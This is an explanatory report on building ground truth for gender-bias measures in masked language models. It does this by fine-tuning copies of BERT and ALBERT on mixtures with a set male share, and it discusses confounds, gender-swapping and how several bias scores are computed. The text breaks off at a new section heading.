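# Using controlled fine-tuning on gendered corpora to build ground truth for bias metrics in language models

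## Why bias measures need models whose bias is known

Controlled fine-tuning on gendered corpora is a way to test measures of gender bias in language models. An experimenter makes several copies of one model, trains each copy further on text with a chosen balance of male and female sentences, and checks whether a bias measure ranks the copies by that balance. Researchers have proposed dozens of bias measures but have had little to test them against. Most of this work treats gender as two categories, male and female, because most of the measures do.

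### Masked language models and fine-tuning

Most of these experiments use masked language models, which learn by predicting words hidden in a sentence from the words around them. The best known is Google's BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) trained on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, replaced most of these with a blank marker, and adjusted the model to give the original tokens a higher probability.

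After training, anyone can give the model a sentence with a gap and read off a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) uses the example "____ is a doctor.", where BERT gives "He" a probability of 0.615. The sentence doesn't indicate the doctor's gender, so the probability comes from regularities in the training text. Part of it may be unrelated to doctors, since "he" tends to be more probable than "she" whatever the occupation.

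Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of text, and it usually changes all of the model's parameters. The text may carry labels for a task, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, or it may be plain text in which the model continues to predict missing words. Controlled fine-tuning mostly uses plain text. Devlin and colleagues report that their fine-tuning runs take an hour or less on a single Google AI processor. An experimenter can therefore make a dozen copies that share a starting point and differ only in their fine-tuning, using far less computation than training a dozen models from scratch.

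Masked models are still common in classification and search, although text-generating models get most of the attention today. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) reports that BERT's base version had 90 million downloads in March 2025. *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) calls bidirectional encoders, the family that includes BERT, the workhorse of production language processing.

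### Intrinsic and extrinsic measures

An intrinsic bias measure scores a model using its word probabilities or internal vectors, without any application task. One of the simplest compares the probabilities of "he" and "she" before "is a doctor".

An extrinsic bias measure scores a model's behaviour in an application. One common test, BiasInBios, uses a model fine-tuned to guess people's professions from short biographies. The measure is the difference between the share of men and the share of women whose profession the model gets right. If the model recognised 90% of the male surgeons and 70% of the female ones, the gap for surgeons would be 20 percentage points.

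Extrinsic measures are closer to the harm that people care about, but they score the whole system, so a bad result may come from the language model, the task data or both. An intrinsic measure might catch the problem once, in the language model itself. *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) gives that reason for measuring the model directly instead of checking every application built on it. The argument works only if the intrinsic score is right, and controlled fine-tuning mainly tests intrinsic measures.

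### Skew and stereotype

"Gender bias" can mean skew or stereotype, and a model can have one without the other. Skew is a general lean towards one gender across all words or occupations. Stereotype is a difference between words, such as "nurse" leaning female while "engineer" leans male. de Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues (2021) introduced these terms in *Stereotype and Skew*, pointing out that a model that called everybody "he" would be heavily biased without stereotyping any profession.

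The table shows two hypothetical models. Each figure is the probability of "he" divided by the combined probability of "he" and "she", so 0.50 means the two pronouns are equally likely.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| writer | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| nurse | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Average over the three | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Engineer minus nurse | 0.00 | 0.60 |

Model A has skew but no stereotype, and Model B has stereotype but no skew. Averaging over occupations would make Model B look unbiased, while a measure that contrasts engineers with nurses would make Model A look unbiased.

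Ordinary models show both skew and stereotype, in different proportions. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues measured the two with WinoBias, a set of sentences about people in various occupations. Each sentence has one version whose pronoun fits US employment statistics and one whose pronoun goes against them. The researchers hid the pronoun and recorded whether the model gave "he" or "she" the higher probability. Skew is the gap between the model's performance on male and on female pronouns, and stereotype is the gap between its performance on the fitting and the contrary versions, both in percentage points. BERT scored 43.8 for skew and 17.3 for stereotype. DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, scored 61.2 for skew and 1.3 for stereotype, while RoBERTa, a more heavily trained relative, scored 9.2 for skew and 32.8 for stereotype.

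De Vassimon Manela and colleagues interpret this pattern as a possible trade-off. Some of it is probably arithmetic, because DistilBERT chose "he" so consistently that its choices could vary little between occupations.

The distinction between skew and stereotype affects how to interpret the results of controlled fine-tuning. Extra male sentences in the training text may make a model lean male for every occupation without changing the gap between nurse and engineer. That would change the model's skew, but many bias measures are designed to detect stereotype.

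### Measures that disagree

Two intrinsic measures can give conflicting results for the same model and the same sentences. In *Unmasking the Mask*, Kaneko and Bollegala (2021) scored BERT on the gender items of StereoSet, a collection of stereotyped sentences and their opposites. A score of 50 means that the model favours neither kind. BERT scored 63.1 on the measure designed for StereoSet, which indicates clear bias, but 49.8 on the measure that Kaneko and Bollegala proposed, which is almost exactly neutral.

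Small changes in wording can also affect bias scores. Delobelle and colleagues took a measure based on internal vectors and placed the same words in several carrier sentences that were supposed to add no meaning. They then used each carrier to score random subsets of professions. "There is the ____" and "The ____ is there" contain the same words, yet their scores had a slight negative correlation. They reasoned that two accurate measures must rank the subsets alike, so if the rankings differ, at least one measure is wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

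Comparisons with extrinsic measures have not validated intrinsic ones. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds across 19 language models. For gender stereotypes, the correlations were −0.32 and −0.21, neither statistically significant, whereas agreement would have produced clearly positive correlations. An earlier study of word vectors, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), found positive correlations only in very restricted settings.

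Part of the problem is how the measures were compared. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated that earlier study, using both kinds of measure on the same bias with the same words. The correlations with WinoBias became moderate to high, but those with hate speech detection stayed near zero. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that a strong correlation disappeared when the intrinsic measure used a different dataset from the extrinsic one.

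The problem persists with newer models. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten extrinsic tools on ten large commercial and open models. Eight of the tools detected occupational gender bias, but their rankings of the models agreed no better than chance (Kendall's W was 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement). Adding six much weaker models to widen the differences did not improve agreement. Guey and colleagues think the tools are more likely to be measuring different things than all measuring the same thing badly. With so few models, their test could have ruled out only strong agreement, but their explanation also fits the older results.

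Comparing bias measures with one another does not show which is right, and ordinary models have no known true bias value to check them against. A simple probability reading cannot serve as that value, because it is itself the output of an intrinsic measure. For example, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023), in *Comparing Intrinsic Gender Bias Evaluation Measures without using Human Annotated Examples*, found that unmodified BERT gives "he" an average probability of 0.48 and "she" 0.28 in front of neutral occupations such as writer and musician. This suggests a male lean, but using it to judge other measures would assume that the measure behind it is correct.

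### The check against human annotators

Before controlled models, the main attempt to check bias measures against an outside standard used human judgements. Kaneko and Bollegala took these from CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 sentence pairs covering nine kinds of bias, with 262 pairs about gender. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the group they mention, as in "Women are always too sensitive about things" and the same sentence about men. Each pair has six annotators. One is the crowdworker who wrote it, whose vote automatically counts in its favour, and the other five checked it.

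Kaneko and Bollegala put the pairs with more than three "biased" votes out of six into a biased group and the rest into another. For a given model, they then scored every pair with each measure and tested whether pairs in the biased group received higher scores.

Classifying pairs as biased or not by their scores requires a threshold. A low threshold flags nearly all the biased pairs but also many of the others, while a high one flags fewer of both. The ROC curve plots the share of biased pairs flagged against the share of other pairs wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under this curve, or AUC, summarizes it in one number, the chance that a randomly chosen pair from the biased group scores higher than a randomly chosen pair from the other group.

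Suppose three biased pairs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two other pairs score 0.5 and 0.1. Comparing each biased pair with each of the other two gives six comparisons, and the biased pair scores higher in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5). The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect measure would reach 1 and random guessing would give 0.5. Values below 0.5 are possible because a measure's scores need not agree with the human votes. On this test, the two measures that Kaneko and Bollegala proposed agreed with the annotators better than the older measures did.

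The check has practical limits, and Kaneko and colleagues later cited several of them as their reason for seeking another method. Recruiting annotators costs money and is hard to do at scale. The work must be repeated for every language, and CrowS-Pairs is in English. Its annotators all lived in the United States, so their votes reflect what Americans recognise as a stereotype. The check also can't be used on measures that don't score CrowS-Pairs sentences, such as one that compares "he" and "she" in front of a list of occupations, because they produce no scores to compare with the votes.

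The votes are also a flawed standard. Nangia and colleagues had already removed pairs that fewer than three of the six annotators approved, so the "not biased" group is likely to consist largely of pairs on which the annotators split evenly and to contain few harmless sentences.

A deeper problem is that the annotators' votes describe sentences, while the measure is supposed to describe a model. If a model has no bias, a good measure should not separate the two groups of pairs, so its AUC should be close to 0.5. A high AUC is evidence for a measure only if the model has learned the stereotypes that the annotators recognised, and we don't know how far it has learned them.

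### Making the known value

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki proposed making models with a known bias instead of estimating the bias of existing ones. A controlled model is a copy of a model fine-tuned on data in which the experimenter has set the direction or amount of bias. They set the male share, *r*, which is the fraction of training sentences that contain male words and no female words; the remaining sentences contain female words only. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, had already retrained BERT on biased data for a similar purpose. The method resembles checking a thermometer in baths of known temperature, where the thermometer is faulty if its reading does not rise from the coolest bath to the warmest. However, a bath's temperature is the quantity a thermometer measures, while the male share describes the training text, and the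 resulting model's bias must be inferred from it. BERT seems to lean male before fine-tuning, so equal shares do not guarantee a neutral copy. Raising the male share might also increase skew without changing stereotype, in which case a sound measure of stereotype would correctly give every copy the same score and therefore fail the test.

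## Building the corpora and the series of controlled models

Kaneko and colleagues collect the sentences for their controlled models automatically from ordinary text. They need people to supply only two short word lists, so the method should be fairly easy to apply to other languages, although they tried it only in English.

### Collecting the sentences

The female list has ten words: she, woman, female, her, wife, mother, girl, sister, daughter and girlfriend. The male list has eleven: he, man, male, him, his, husband, father, boy, brother, son and boyfriend. It is longer because "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his". A sentence enters the male set if it contains at least one male word and no female word, and the female set if the reverse is true. The program leaves out sentences that contain words from both lists or from neither.

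The table sorts five invented sentences by this rule, assuming that only whole words count.

| Sentence | Listed words | Result |
|---|---|---|
| He parked the van behind the bakery. | he | Male set |
| My sister repairs engines. | sister | Female set |
| The surgeon phoned her husband. | her, husband | Dropped |
| Maria won the seat by 200 votes. | none | Ignored |
| The actress thanked the man at the door. | man | Male set |

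The sentence about Maria is about a woman, but the lists contain no names. They also omit plurals such as "women", titles such as "Mrs" and nouns such as "actress", which is why the last sentence counts as male. The male share therefore reflects which listed words occur in the text and is only a proxy for how much of the text is about men.

Dropping the mixed sentences keeps the two sets apart, but it also removes most mentions of couples and many of parents and children, because phrases like "her husband", "his wife", "his mother" and "her son" contain a word from both lists. The word "husband" remains mainly in sentences with no female word, such as "My husband is late again."

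Kaneko and colleagues ran the procedure separately on News Crawl 2021, a collection of online news, and BookCorpus, a collection of free books from the website Smashwords. They took 2 million male and 2 million female sentences from each. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021) reports that BookCorpus has 11,038 books, 26.1% of them romances and 13.6% fantasy, but that only 7,185 are unique, so the same sentence can appear several times in a training set. BookCorpus was also part of BERT's original training text, so fine-tuning on it mostly repeats text BERT was already trained on, with a new gender balance, whereas the 2021 news is more recent than BERT.

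Sentences with male pronouns are more common than sentences with female ones. Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, counted both in several corpora. In the One Billion Word Benchmark, a news corpus, 5.37 million sentences had a male pronoun and 1.62 million had a female one. *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) reports the same threefold difference. In BookCorpus the counts were 18.7 million and 13.5 million. The natural male share is therefore about 0.77 in news and 0.58 in books, if sentences with both kinds of pronoun count once on each side. Kaneko and colleagues cut the male and female sets to the same size before mixing them, so they can choose any male share. An equal mixture of news sentences has a much lower male share than ordinary news.

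### Mixing by the male share

For a male share *r* and a set size *N*, the training set consists of *r* × *N* sentences picked at random from the male set and (1 − *r*) × *N* picked at random from the female set. With *N* at 2 million and *r* at 0.3, that gives 600,000 male sentences and 1.4 million female ones. Every mixture contains 2 million sentences, so no copy gets more training text than another. (Readers who consult the original should know that its description of the sampling step swaps the male and female sets. It also states that *r* = 1 means only male sentences, and the results fit that direction.)

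Kaneko and colleagues used eleven values of *r*, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They fine-tuned the base versions of BERT and ALBERT, a much smaller relative of BERT that reuses the same parameters in all its layers. Fine-tuning both models on eleven mixtures from each of the two sources produced 44 controlled models. They monitored training with a further 100,000 sentences of development data, which the models did not learn from. They kept the default training settings of a standard software library and ran the work on four graphics processors.

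The model trains on the usual task of predicting hidden words. If 15% of the tokens are hidden, a 20-token sentence loses three on average, and sometimes one of them is a pronoun. In the all-male set, that pronoun is always "he", "him" or "his", so the model learns to raise the probability of these words, largely regardless of the rest of the sentence. More often, the hidden tokens are other words, and a visible "he" or "she" helps the model predict them. The model then learns which subjects, verbs and occupations occur in sentences about men or about women. Both kinds of learning happen in the same run and are affected by *r*.

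### The pronoun check

Before using such copies to judge a bias measure, an experimenter needs a manipulation check, a test of whether fine-tuning changed the models as intended. Kaneko and colleagues filled the template "____ is a/an [occupation]" with neutral occupations such as writer and musician. They computed the average probability that each news-trained copy gave to "he" and to "she" in the gap. If the mixing works, "he" should become more probable as *r* rises.

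It did so for both BERT and ALBERT. The copies at *r* = 1 gave "he" a high probability, and the copies at *r* = 0 did the same for "she". The table compares the untouched models with the copies trained on equal shares.

| | he | she | he ÷ (he + she) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, untouched | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| ALBERT, untouched | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Either model at *r* = 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

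Fine-tuning shifted the balance between "he" and "she" and also raised their combined probability, from 0.76 in untouched BERT to nearly 1 at *r* = 0.5. This is probably because every fine-tuning sentence contains a gendered word, so all eleven copies learn to predict one, whatever their male share. The raw probability of "he" is therefore a poor measure of how the balance changed. In BERT it barely moves, from 0.48 to about 0.5, while the probability of "she" rises from 0.28 to about 0.5 and the male lean disappears.

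The copies also respond unevenly to *r*. Kaneko and colleagues report that when *r* is below 0.2 or above 0.8, the favoured pronoun's probability exceeds its share of the data. Since no probability can exceed 1, this must refer to the copies at 0.1 and 0.9. At *r* = 0.1, female sentences make up 90% of the text and the model gives "she" a probability above 0.9. That leaves less than 0.1 between this copy and the all-female one, while the steps in the middle are larger than 0.1 on average. The copies stay in order, but neighbours at the two ends are harder to tell apart. Kaneko and colleagues conclude that finer steps of *r* might not give finer control there.

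They also tested one sentence from CrowS-Pairs: "____ doesn't have time for the family due to work obligations." Before fine-tuning, BERT gave "he" and "she" about equal probabilities, even though it leans male for writers and musicians. Across the fine-tuned copies, "he" again became more probable as *r* rose.

Models trained on text with similar male shares can differ in their pronoun probabilities. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and BookCorpus, which have a combined male share of about 0.66 by Tan and Celis's counts. BERT scores close to that on the neutral occupations, at 0.63, but ALBERT scores 0.74 after training on similar text. This does not affect comparisons within a series, because all the copies start from the same model, but *r* = 0.7 may not represent the same amount of bias in BERT and in ALBERT.

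The check shows that the news-trained copies differ in skew. It provides little evidence about stereotype, because it averages over occupations chosen to be neutral. Kaneko and colleagues show the probability curves only for the news-trained copies, so the book-trained ones lack an equivalent check.

### Topic changes along with gender

The all-male and all-female training sets share no sentences. They differ in all the text around the pronouns as well as in the pronouns themselves, and men and women tend to appear in different kinds of text.

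Tan and Celis measured part of this difference when they counted occupations in their corpora. In the news corpus, 3.40% of the sentences with a male pronoun mentioned a stereotypically male occupation, against 2.12% of the sentences with a female pronoun. The figures for stereotypically female occupations were 1.52% and 2.28%. If the mined news sentences follow these rates, about 68,000 sentences in the all-male set mention a stereotypically male occupation, against 42,000 in the all-female set. About 30,000 sentences in the all-male set mention a stereotypically female occupation, against 46,000 in the all-female set. The training data at *r* = 1 thus cont​ain not only more "he" but also more mentions of stereotypically male occupations and fewer of stereotypically female ones. Occupations are much rarer in BookCorpus, where no rate exceeds 0.51%, so this part of the difference is smaller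 there.

More recent news shows a similar pattern for topics. *Structural Under-Representation of Women in News* (Habereder, Kneib and colleagues, 2026) analysed the share of quotes that came from women in Canadian articles from 2019 to 2024, and grouped combinations of topic, world region and year by this share. In the group with the highest average, 0.31, health and culture made up more than half of the combinations. The largest group averaged 0.25, and stories about conflicts, companies and the economy had low shares in every region. The share depended more on topic than on region. The study measured quotes rather than pronouns, but a program that collects "she" sentences from such a source will probably gather more sentences about health and culture, and one that collects "he" sentences will probably gather more about business and war.

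Two things change together here, so an effect could come from either. Statisticians call this confounding. Suppose a bias measure gives higher scores to copies with a higher male share. The scores may reflect the model's lean towards "he", which the experimenter wants to measure, but they may also reflect the extra sentences about companies and conflicts, which would alter some of the model's word probabilities even if nobody in them had a gender. Measures that compare two versions of the same sentence partly avoid this problem, since both versions have the same topic.

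The confound also affects the stereotype in the training text, and in an unexpected way. Applying Tan and Celis's news rates to the mixing rule gives the share of male sentences among those that mention each kind of occupation:

| Male share *r* | Stereotypically male occupations | Stereotypically female occupations | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 15% | 7% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 40% | 22 |
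| 0.9 | 94% | 86% | 8 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

At *r* = 0.5, for example, the male sentences contribute 3.40 parts and the female ones 2.12 parts to the stereotypically male occupations, so the male share is 3.40 ÷ 5.52, or 62%. These numbers are rough because Tan and Celis used a different news corpus and kept sentences with both kinds of pronoun. But the shape of the gap doesn't depend on the exact rates. Occupations cannot differ in gender when all sentences have the same gender, so the gap must be zero at both ends and largest somewhere in between.

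The male share therefore rises steadily along the series, while the stereotype in the text rises and then falls. The mixture with neutral overall gender is close to the most stereotyped one. The copies may not follow this pattern, because each keeps some of what the original model had learned about nurses and engineers. But the way these corpora are built gives no reason to expect a copy's stereotype to increase with *r*.

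Mining and mixing is nevertheless much better controlled than a comparison of ready-made corpora. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Different Corpora*, Babaeianjelodar, Lorenz and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on ten existing datasets and measured how closely the vectors of 320 professions align with a gender direction in the model's vector space. The score was 0.0509 for BERT before fine-tuning, 0.0519 after training on questions about Wikipedia passages, 0.0963 after training on sentences from linguistics publications, and 0.1271 after training on RtGender, a collection of online responses to people of known gender. The high RtGender score may not be due to gendered language, because the ten datasets also differ in topic, training task and size, which ranges from 636 lines to more than 390,000. In the series of Kaneko and colleagues, the source, the task and the amount of text are constant,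 which leaves content as the main uncontrolled difference.

### Swapping gender words in fixed sentences

An experimenter can hold the content constant by changing only the gender words in each sentence. For example, "her" becomes "his" in "The manager was taken aback by her directness". Researchers mostly use this technique to reduce bias, in a method called counterfactual data augmentation. They add a gender-swapped copy of each sentence to the corpus, so that men and women appear in identical contexts.

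Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, collected a few thousand news sentences that each contained a gendered pronoun and one of 60 occupations. They paired each sentence with a gender-swapped copy and continued BERT's training on the pairs for 200 passes. To measure bias, they placed each occupation in 51 sentence frames, such as "____ dreams of being a good [occupation]", and took the base-2 logarithm of the probability of "he" divided by that of "she". They averaged this over the frames for each occupation, took the absolute value, and averaged the results over the occupations.

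For "he" and "she", the score of BERT's base version fell from 1.27 to 0.08. On a non-logarithmic scale, the two pronouns differed by a factor of about 2.4 for a typical occupation before training and by about 6% afterwards. For "his" and "her", the score fell from 2.51 to 0.36. BERT's accuracy at sorting film reviews into positive and negative was virtually unchanged in the "he" and "she" experiment (0.923 before and 0.924 after). A few thousand sentences can thus be enough to change a model's pronoun probabilities substantially. However, Hossain and colleagues tested the same 60 occupations they had used to select the training text, so the result may be less general than it looks.

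The score in this experiment drops the sign, so a copy that leans male by a factor of two for every occupation gets the same score as one that leans female by the same factor. Along a series from *r* = 0 to *r* = 1, such a score should fall and then rise, so it would fail a test that expects a steady increase. Hossain and colleagues repeated the training five times with different random seeds. The final "his" and "her" score had a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.12, so identical data can produce noticeably different copies. Kaneko and colleagues describe only one copy for each mixture, so it is unclear how much of the difference between neighbouring copies is due to chance.

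Swapping gender words in the fine-tuning data does not always have an effect. Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, used 50,000 film reviews, half for training and half for testing. They created an all-male and an all-female version of each test review and defined bias as the difference between the two versions' sentiment scores. The training reviews came in three forms: unchanged, with the gender words removed, or balanced by including both a male and a female version of each review. Combining these three forms with seven pretrained models and three lists of gender words gave 63 classifiers.

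Of these, 57 showed a statistically significant bias, 41 in favour of the male versions and 16 in favour of the female ones. The differences were small, averaging between 0.0016 and 0.0172 in absolute size on a scale from 0 to 1. Balancing or removing the gender words in the training reviews had no consistent effect, while the choice of pretrained model made a clear difference. This is compatible with the results from plain text, because a sentiment classifier learns to predict a label, and gender words help little in predicting whether a reviewer liked the film. A model trained on plain text has to predict the gender words themselves, so their frequencies influence it directly.

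The tightest control comes from experiments that repeat part of a model's original training. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, did this with text-generating models of four sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They restarted each model from a saved version and repeated the last 7% of training with the same text in the same order, but with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. For one model they also repeated the last 21%. They argue that comparing two different datasets would have changed many other factors that they could not control.

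Scores for gender stereotypes fell at every model size on both WinoBias and CrowS-Pairs. On WinoBias, the largest model went from favouring the stereotyped pronoun to favouring the opposite one. Part of the fall could come from a skew towards one pronoun. If half the items have a male stereotype and half a female one, a model that always answers "she" will choose the stereotyped pronoun half the time and look unbiased. The largest model's reversal would need some further explanation.

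Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made the swap more selective. They retrained two sizes of the text-generating model OLMo 2 from intermediate points in its training, changing pronouns only in documents that mentioned a profession for which the model had shown bias. They made the pronouns female for stereotypically male professions and male for stereotypically female ones. Bias on WinoBias fell in both sizes and for both groups of professions, but did not disappear. They don't claim that pronouns near professions are the only cause of the bias.

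The first difficulty with swapping is grammar. English "her" can correspond to "him" or "his", and "his" can correspond to "her" or "hers", so a simple word list can turn "the book was his" into "the book was her". Nadkarni and colleagues used a program that analyses sentence structure to choose the right form. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, used fixed rules that swap the gender words, adjust the grammar where necessary and leave the other text unchanged.

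Swapping gender words can also distort a sentence's meaning. One of Hossain and colleagues' swapped sentences turns "give this guy some tips" into "give this feminine some tips". If every gender word in a sentence takes the same gender, as in Jentzsch and Turan's test reviews, "her husband" becomes "his husband" in the male version and "her wife" in the female one, so both versions describe a same-sex couple. Exchanging each word for its opposite gives "his wife", which is natural but still mixes male and female words.

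Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) argue in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* that swapped text can fit real language poorly and make a model worse at predicting words. They have a larger language model rewrite each swapped sentence with more context, then filter out the rewrites on which the smaller model is most uncertain. They report lower bias than with plain swapping and no loss of language ability. This seems sensible for reducing bias, but it suits controlled models less well because the larger model may add different details to a sentence about a woman than to one about a man. Topic would then be correlated with gender again.

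Swapping gender words can also produce a graded series, although these studies each stop at one or two settings. Parihar and colleagues mention a variant that replaces gender words with a certain probability instead of adding a second copy of the sentence. An experimenter could take 2 million fixed sentences and, for a male share of *r* = 0.3, write a random 600,000 of them with male words and the rest with female words. Repeating this for other values of *r* would produce training sets that describe the same events in the same order. Each occupation would have a male share of about *r*, so the gap between stereotypically male and female occupations would be close to zero in every training set. The series would therefore vary the skew of the text but not its stereotype. A sound measure of skew should rank the resulting models by *r*, but testing a measure of stereotype requires a different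 male share for different occupations.

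## What the tested measures compute and how they should respond

Kaneko and colleagues used their controlled models to test five bias measures, all of which use the model's word probabilities. They expected an accurate measure's score to follow the male share, but they didn't examine in their paper whether the formulas allow this. The predictions below of how each score should respond are therefore derived from the formulas for this report, not taken from the cited papers.

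### The template-based score

Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, proposed the template-based score to measure how strongly BERT associates a word such as "programmer" with each gender. The probability of "he" in "____ is a programmer" is not enough for this, because BERT may favour "he" in any sentence of that form. They therefore also hide the occupation and record the probability of "he" in "____ is a ____", which they call the prior probability. Dividing the probability with "programmer" by the prior shows how much the word "programmer" raises or lowers the chance of "he". They do the same for "she", take the logarithm of each ratio, and subtract:

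score = log [P(he | programmer) ÷ P(he | blank)] − log [P(she | programmer) ÷ P(she | blank)]

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "he" and 0.3 to "she" when the occupation is blank, and 0.8 and 0.1 when it is "programmer". The word "programmer" multiplies the probability of "he" by 4/3 and that of "she" by 1/3. With natural logarithms, the score is ln(4/3) − ln(1/3) = 0.29 − (−1.10) = 1.39. A positive score means that the model's predictions lean more male with "programmer" than with the occupation blank. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) describes the same correction as subtracting the model's prior bias, since the logarithm of a ratio is the difference between the logarithms.

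The correction completely removes a skew that is the same in both templates. If a copy gives "he" 0.8 and "she" 0.2 in both, the template-based score is log (0.8 ÷ 0.8) − log (0.2 ÷ 0.2), which is 0. A copy with the opposite skew, 0.2 for "he" and 0.8 for "she", also scores 0. The score measures stereotype, so it should stay the same when only the skew changes.

The template-based score should also stay constant across the series for the mined sentences, in which occupations do differ by gender. In Tan and Celis's news counts, male sentences mention stereotypically male occupations about 1.6 times as often as female sentences do (3.40 ÷ 2.12). Among sentences that mention such an occupation, the odds that a sentence is male are therefore about 1.6 times the odds in the whole training set, for any male share *r* between 0 and 1. A model that reproduced these odds exactly would score log 1.6,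 or 0.47, for these occupations at *r* = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. For stereotypically female occupations, the factor is 0.67 and the score is −0.41. The gap between the two groups in percentage points is largest in the middle of the series, but the score stays constant because it compares odds, and their ratio doesn't change.

Real copies may deviate from this prediction because fine-tuning may not shift the two templates equally. "____ is a ____" gives the model almost no context, so its probabilities might change either more or less than those in "____ is a programmer". The score would then drift along the series, but the formula does not imply that it would rise.

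Some evidence suggests that the prior doesn't capture BERT's whole lean, even before any fine-tuning. Kurita and colleagues scored job titles from the 1,000 best-paid records in a Maryland county's payroll and found that 88.5% were more strongly associated with men, but so were 80.0% of a list of positive adjectives and 78.9% of a list of negative ones. If the prior reflected BERT's average lean, it would be odd for about four fifths of both lists to fall on the male side of it. The score was still more sensitive than the vector-based measure they compared it with. It detected significant associations in all five of their tests adapted from research on human bias, while the vector-based measure detected none in BERT.

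### Four ways to score a pair of sentences

The other four measures compare a stereotypical sentence with a nearly identical alternative, such as "She is a nurse" and "He is a nurse". A masked model gives probabilities for single words and not for whole sentences. A common substitute is the pseudo-log-likelihood, which hides each word in turn, takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the hidden word, and adds up the results:

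PLL(*S*) = Σ log P(*w* | the rest of *S*), summed over all words *w* in sentence *S*

Probabilities are at most 1, so the logarithms are zero or negative, and a total closer to zero means a more probable sentence. The total is called "pseudo" because each probability depends on the words on both sides, so their product is not a true probability of the sentence.

The four measures adapt this idea by changing which words the model predicts and which words it can see. Let *M* be the words that differ between the two sentences and *U* the words they share. In the nurse example, *M* is "she" or "he" and *U* is "is", "a" and "nurse".

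- **StereoSet score:** (1 ÷ number of words in *M*) × Σ log P(*w* | *U*), summed over the words in *M*. Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, hide the words that differ and ask how probable they are, given the shared words.
- **CrowS-Pairs score:** Σ log P(*w* | the rest of *U*, and *M*), summed over the words in *U*. Nangia and colleagues do the reverse. They hide the shared words one at a time and always leave the gender word visible.
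- **All Unmasked Likelihood (AUL):** (1 ÷ number of words in *S*) × Σ log P(*w* | *S*), summed over all words. Kaneko and Bollegala hide nothing. The model sees the complete sentence and has to reproduce every word in it.
- **AUL with attention weights (AULA):** the same as AUL, except that each logarithm is multiplied by the average attention the model gives to that word. Attention weights determine how much each word contributes to the model's representation of the others, and Kaneko and Bollegala use them as a sign of importance, so that words like "a" count for less.

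The probabilities in AUL are below 1, even though the input contains the tokens the model has to predict, because the model loses some information when it compresses the sentence into internal vectors.

The following table gives invented probabilities for the nurse pair.

| Word to predict | What the model sees | "She is a nurse" | "He is a nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| she / he | the other three words | 0.60 | 0.30 |
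| is | the other three words | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| a | the other three words | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| nurse | the other three words | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| she / he | the whole sentence | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| is | the whole sentence | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| a | the whole sentence | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| nurse | the whole sentence | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The StereoSet score uses only the top row, so "She is a nurse" gets log 0.60, or −0.51. The CrowS-Pairs score adds the logarithms of the next three rows, which gives log 0.90 + log 0.90 + log 0.02, or −4.12. AUL averages the logarithms of the last four rows. For AULA, we assume attention weights of 0.2 for the pronoun, 0.1 each for "is" and "a", and 0.6 for "nurse".

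| Measure | "She is a nurse" | "He is a nurse" | Preferred sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet score | −0.51 | −1.20 | She |
| CrowS-Pairs score | −4.12 | −5.51 | She |
| AUL | −0.058 | −0.053 | He |
| AULA | −0.022 | −0.026 | She |

AUL scores the male sentence higher here because the model reproduces "he" with higher probability than "she", and this difference outweighs the higher probability of "nurse" after "she". Weighting by attention reverses the result because "nurse" gets three times the weight of the pronoun.

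Such disagreements also occur with real models. Kaneko and Bollegala scored a CrowS-Pairs sentence claiming that immigrants are "only good at positions without a lot of human interaction" and the same sentence about Americans. With BERT, the CrowS-Pairs score was higher for the sentence about Americans (−31.72 versus −33.84), but the AULA score was higher for the stereotypical sentence about immigrants (−0.01 versus −0.03).

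All four measures end with the same step, which counts the pairs in which the stereotypical sentence has the higher score:

bias score = 100 × (pairs in which the stereotypical sentence wins) ÷ (all pairs)

A score of 50 is supposed to be neutral. The score depends only on which sentence in each pair wins, so a margin of 0.002 counts as much as a margin of 2.

### When a male lean raises or lowers the percentage

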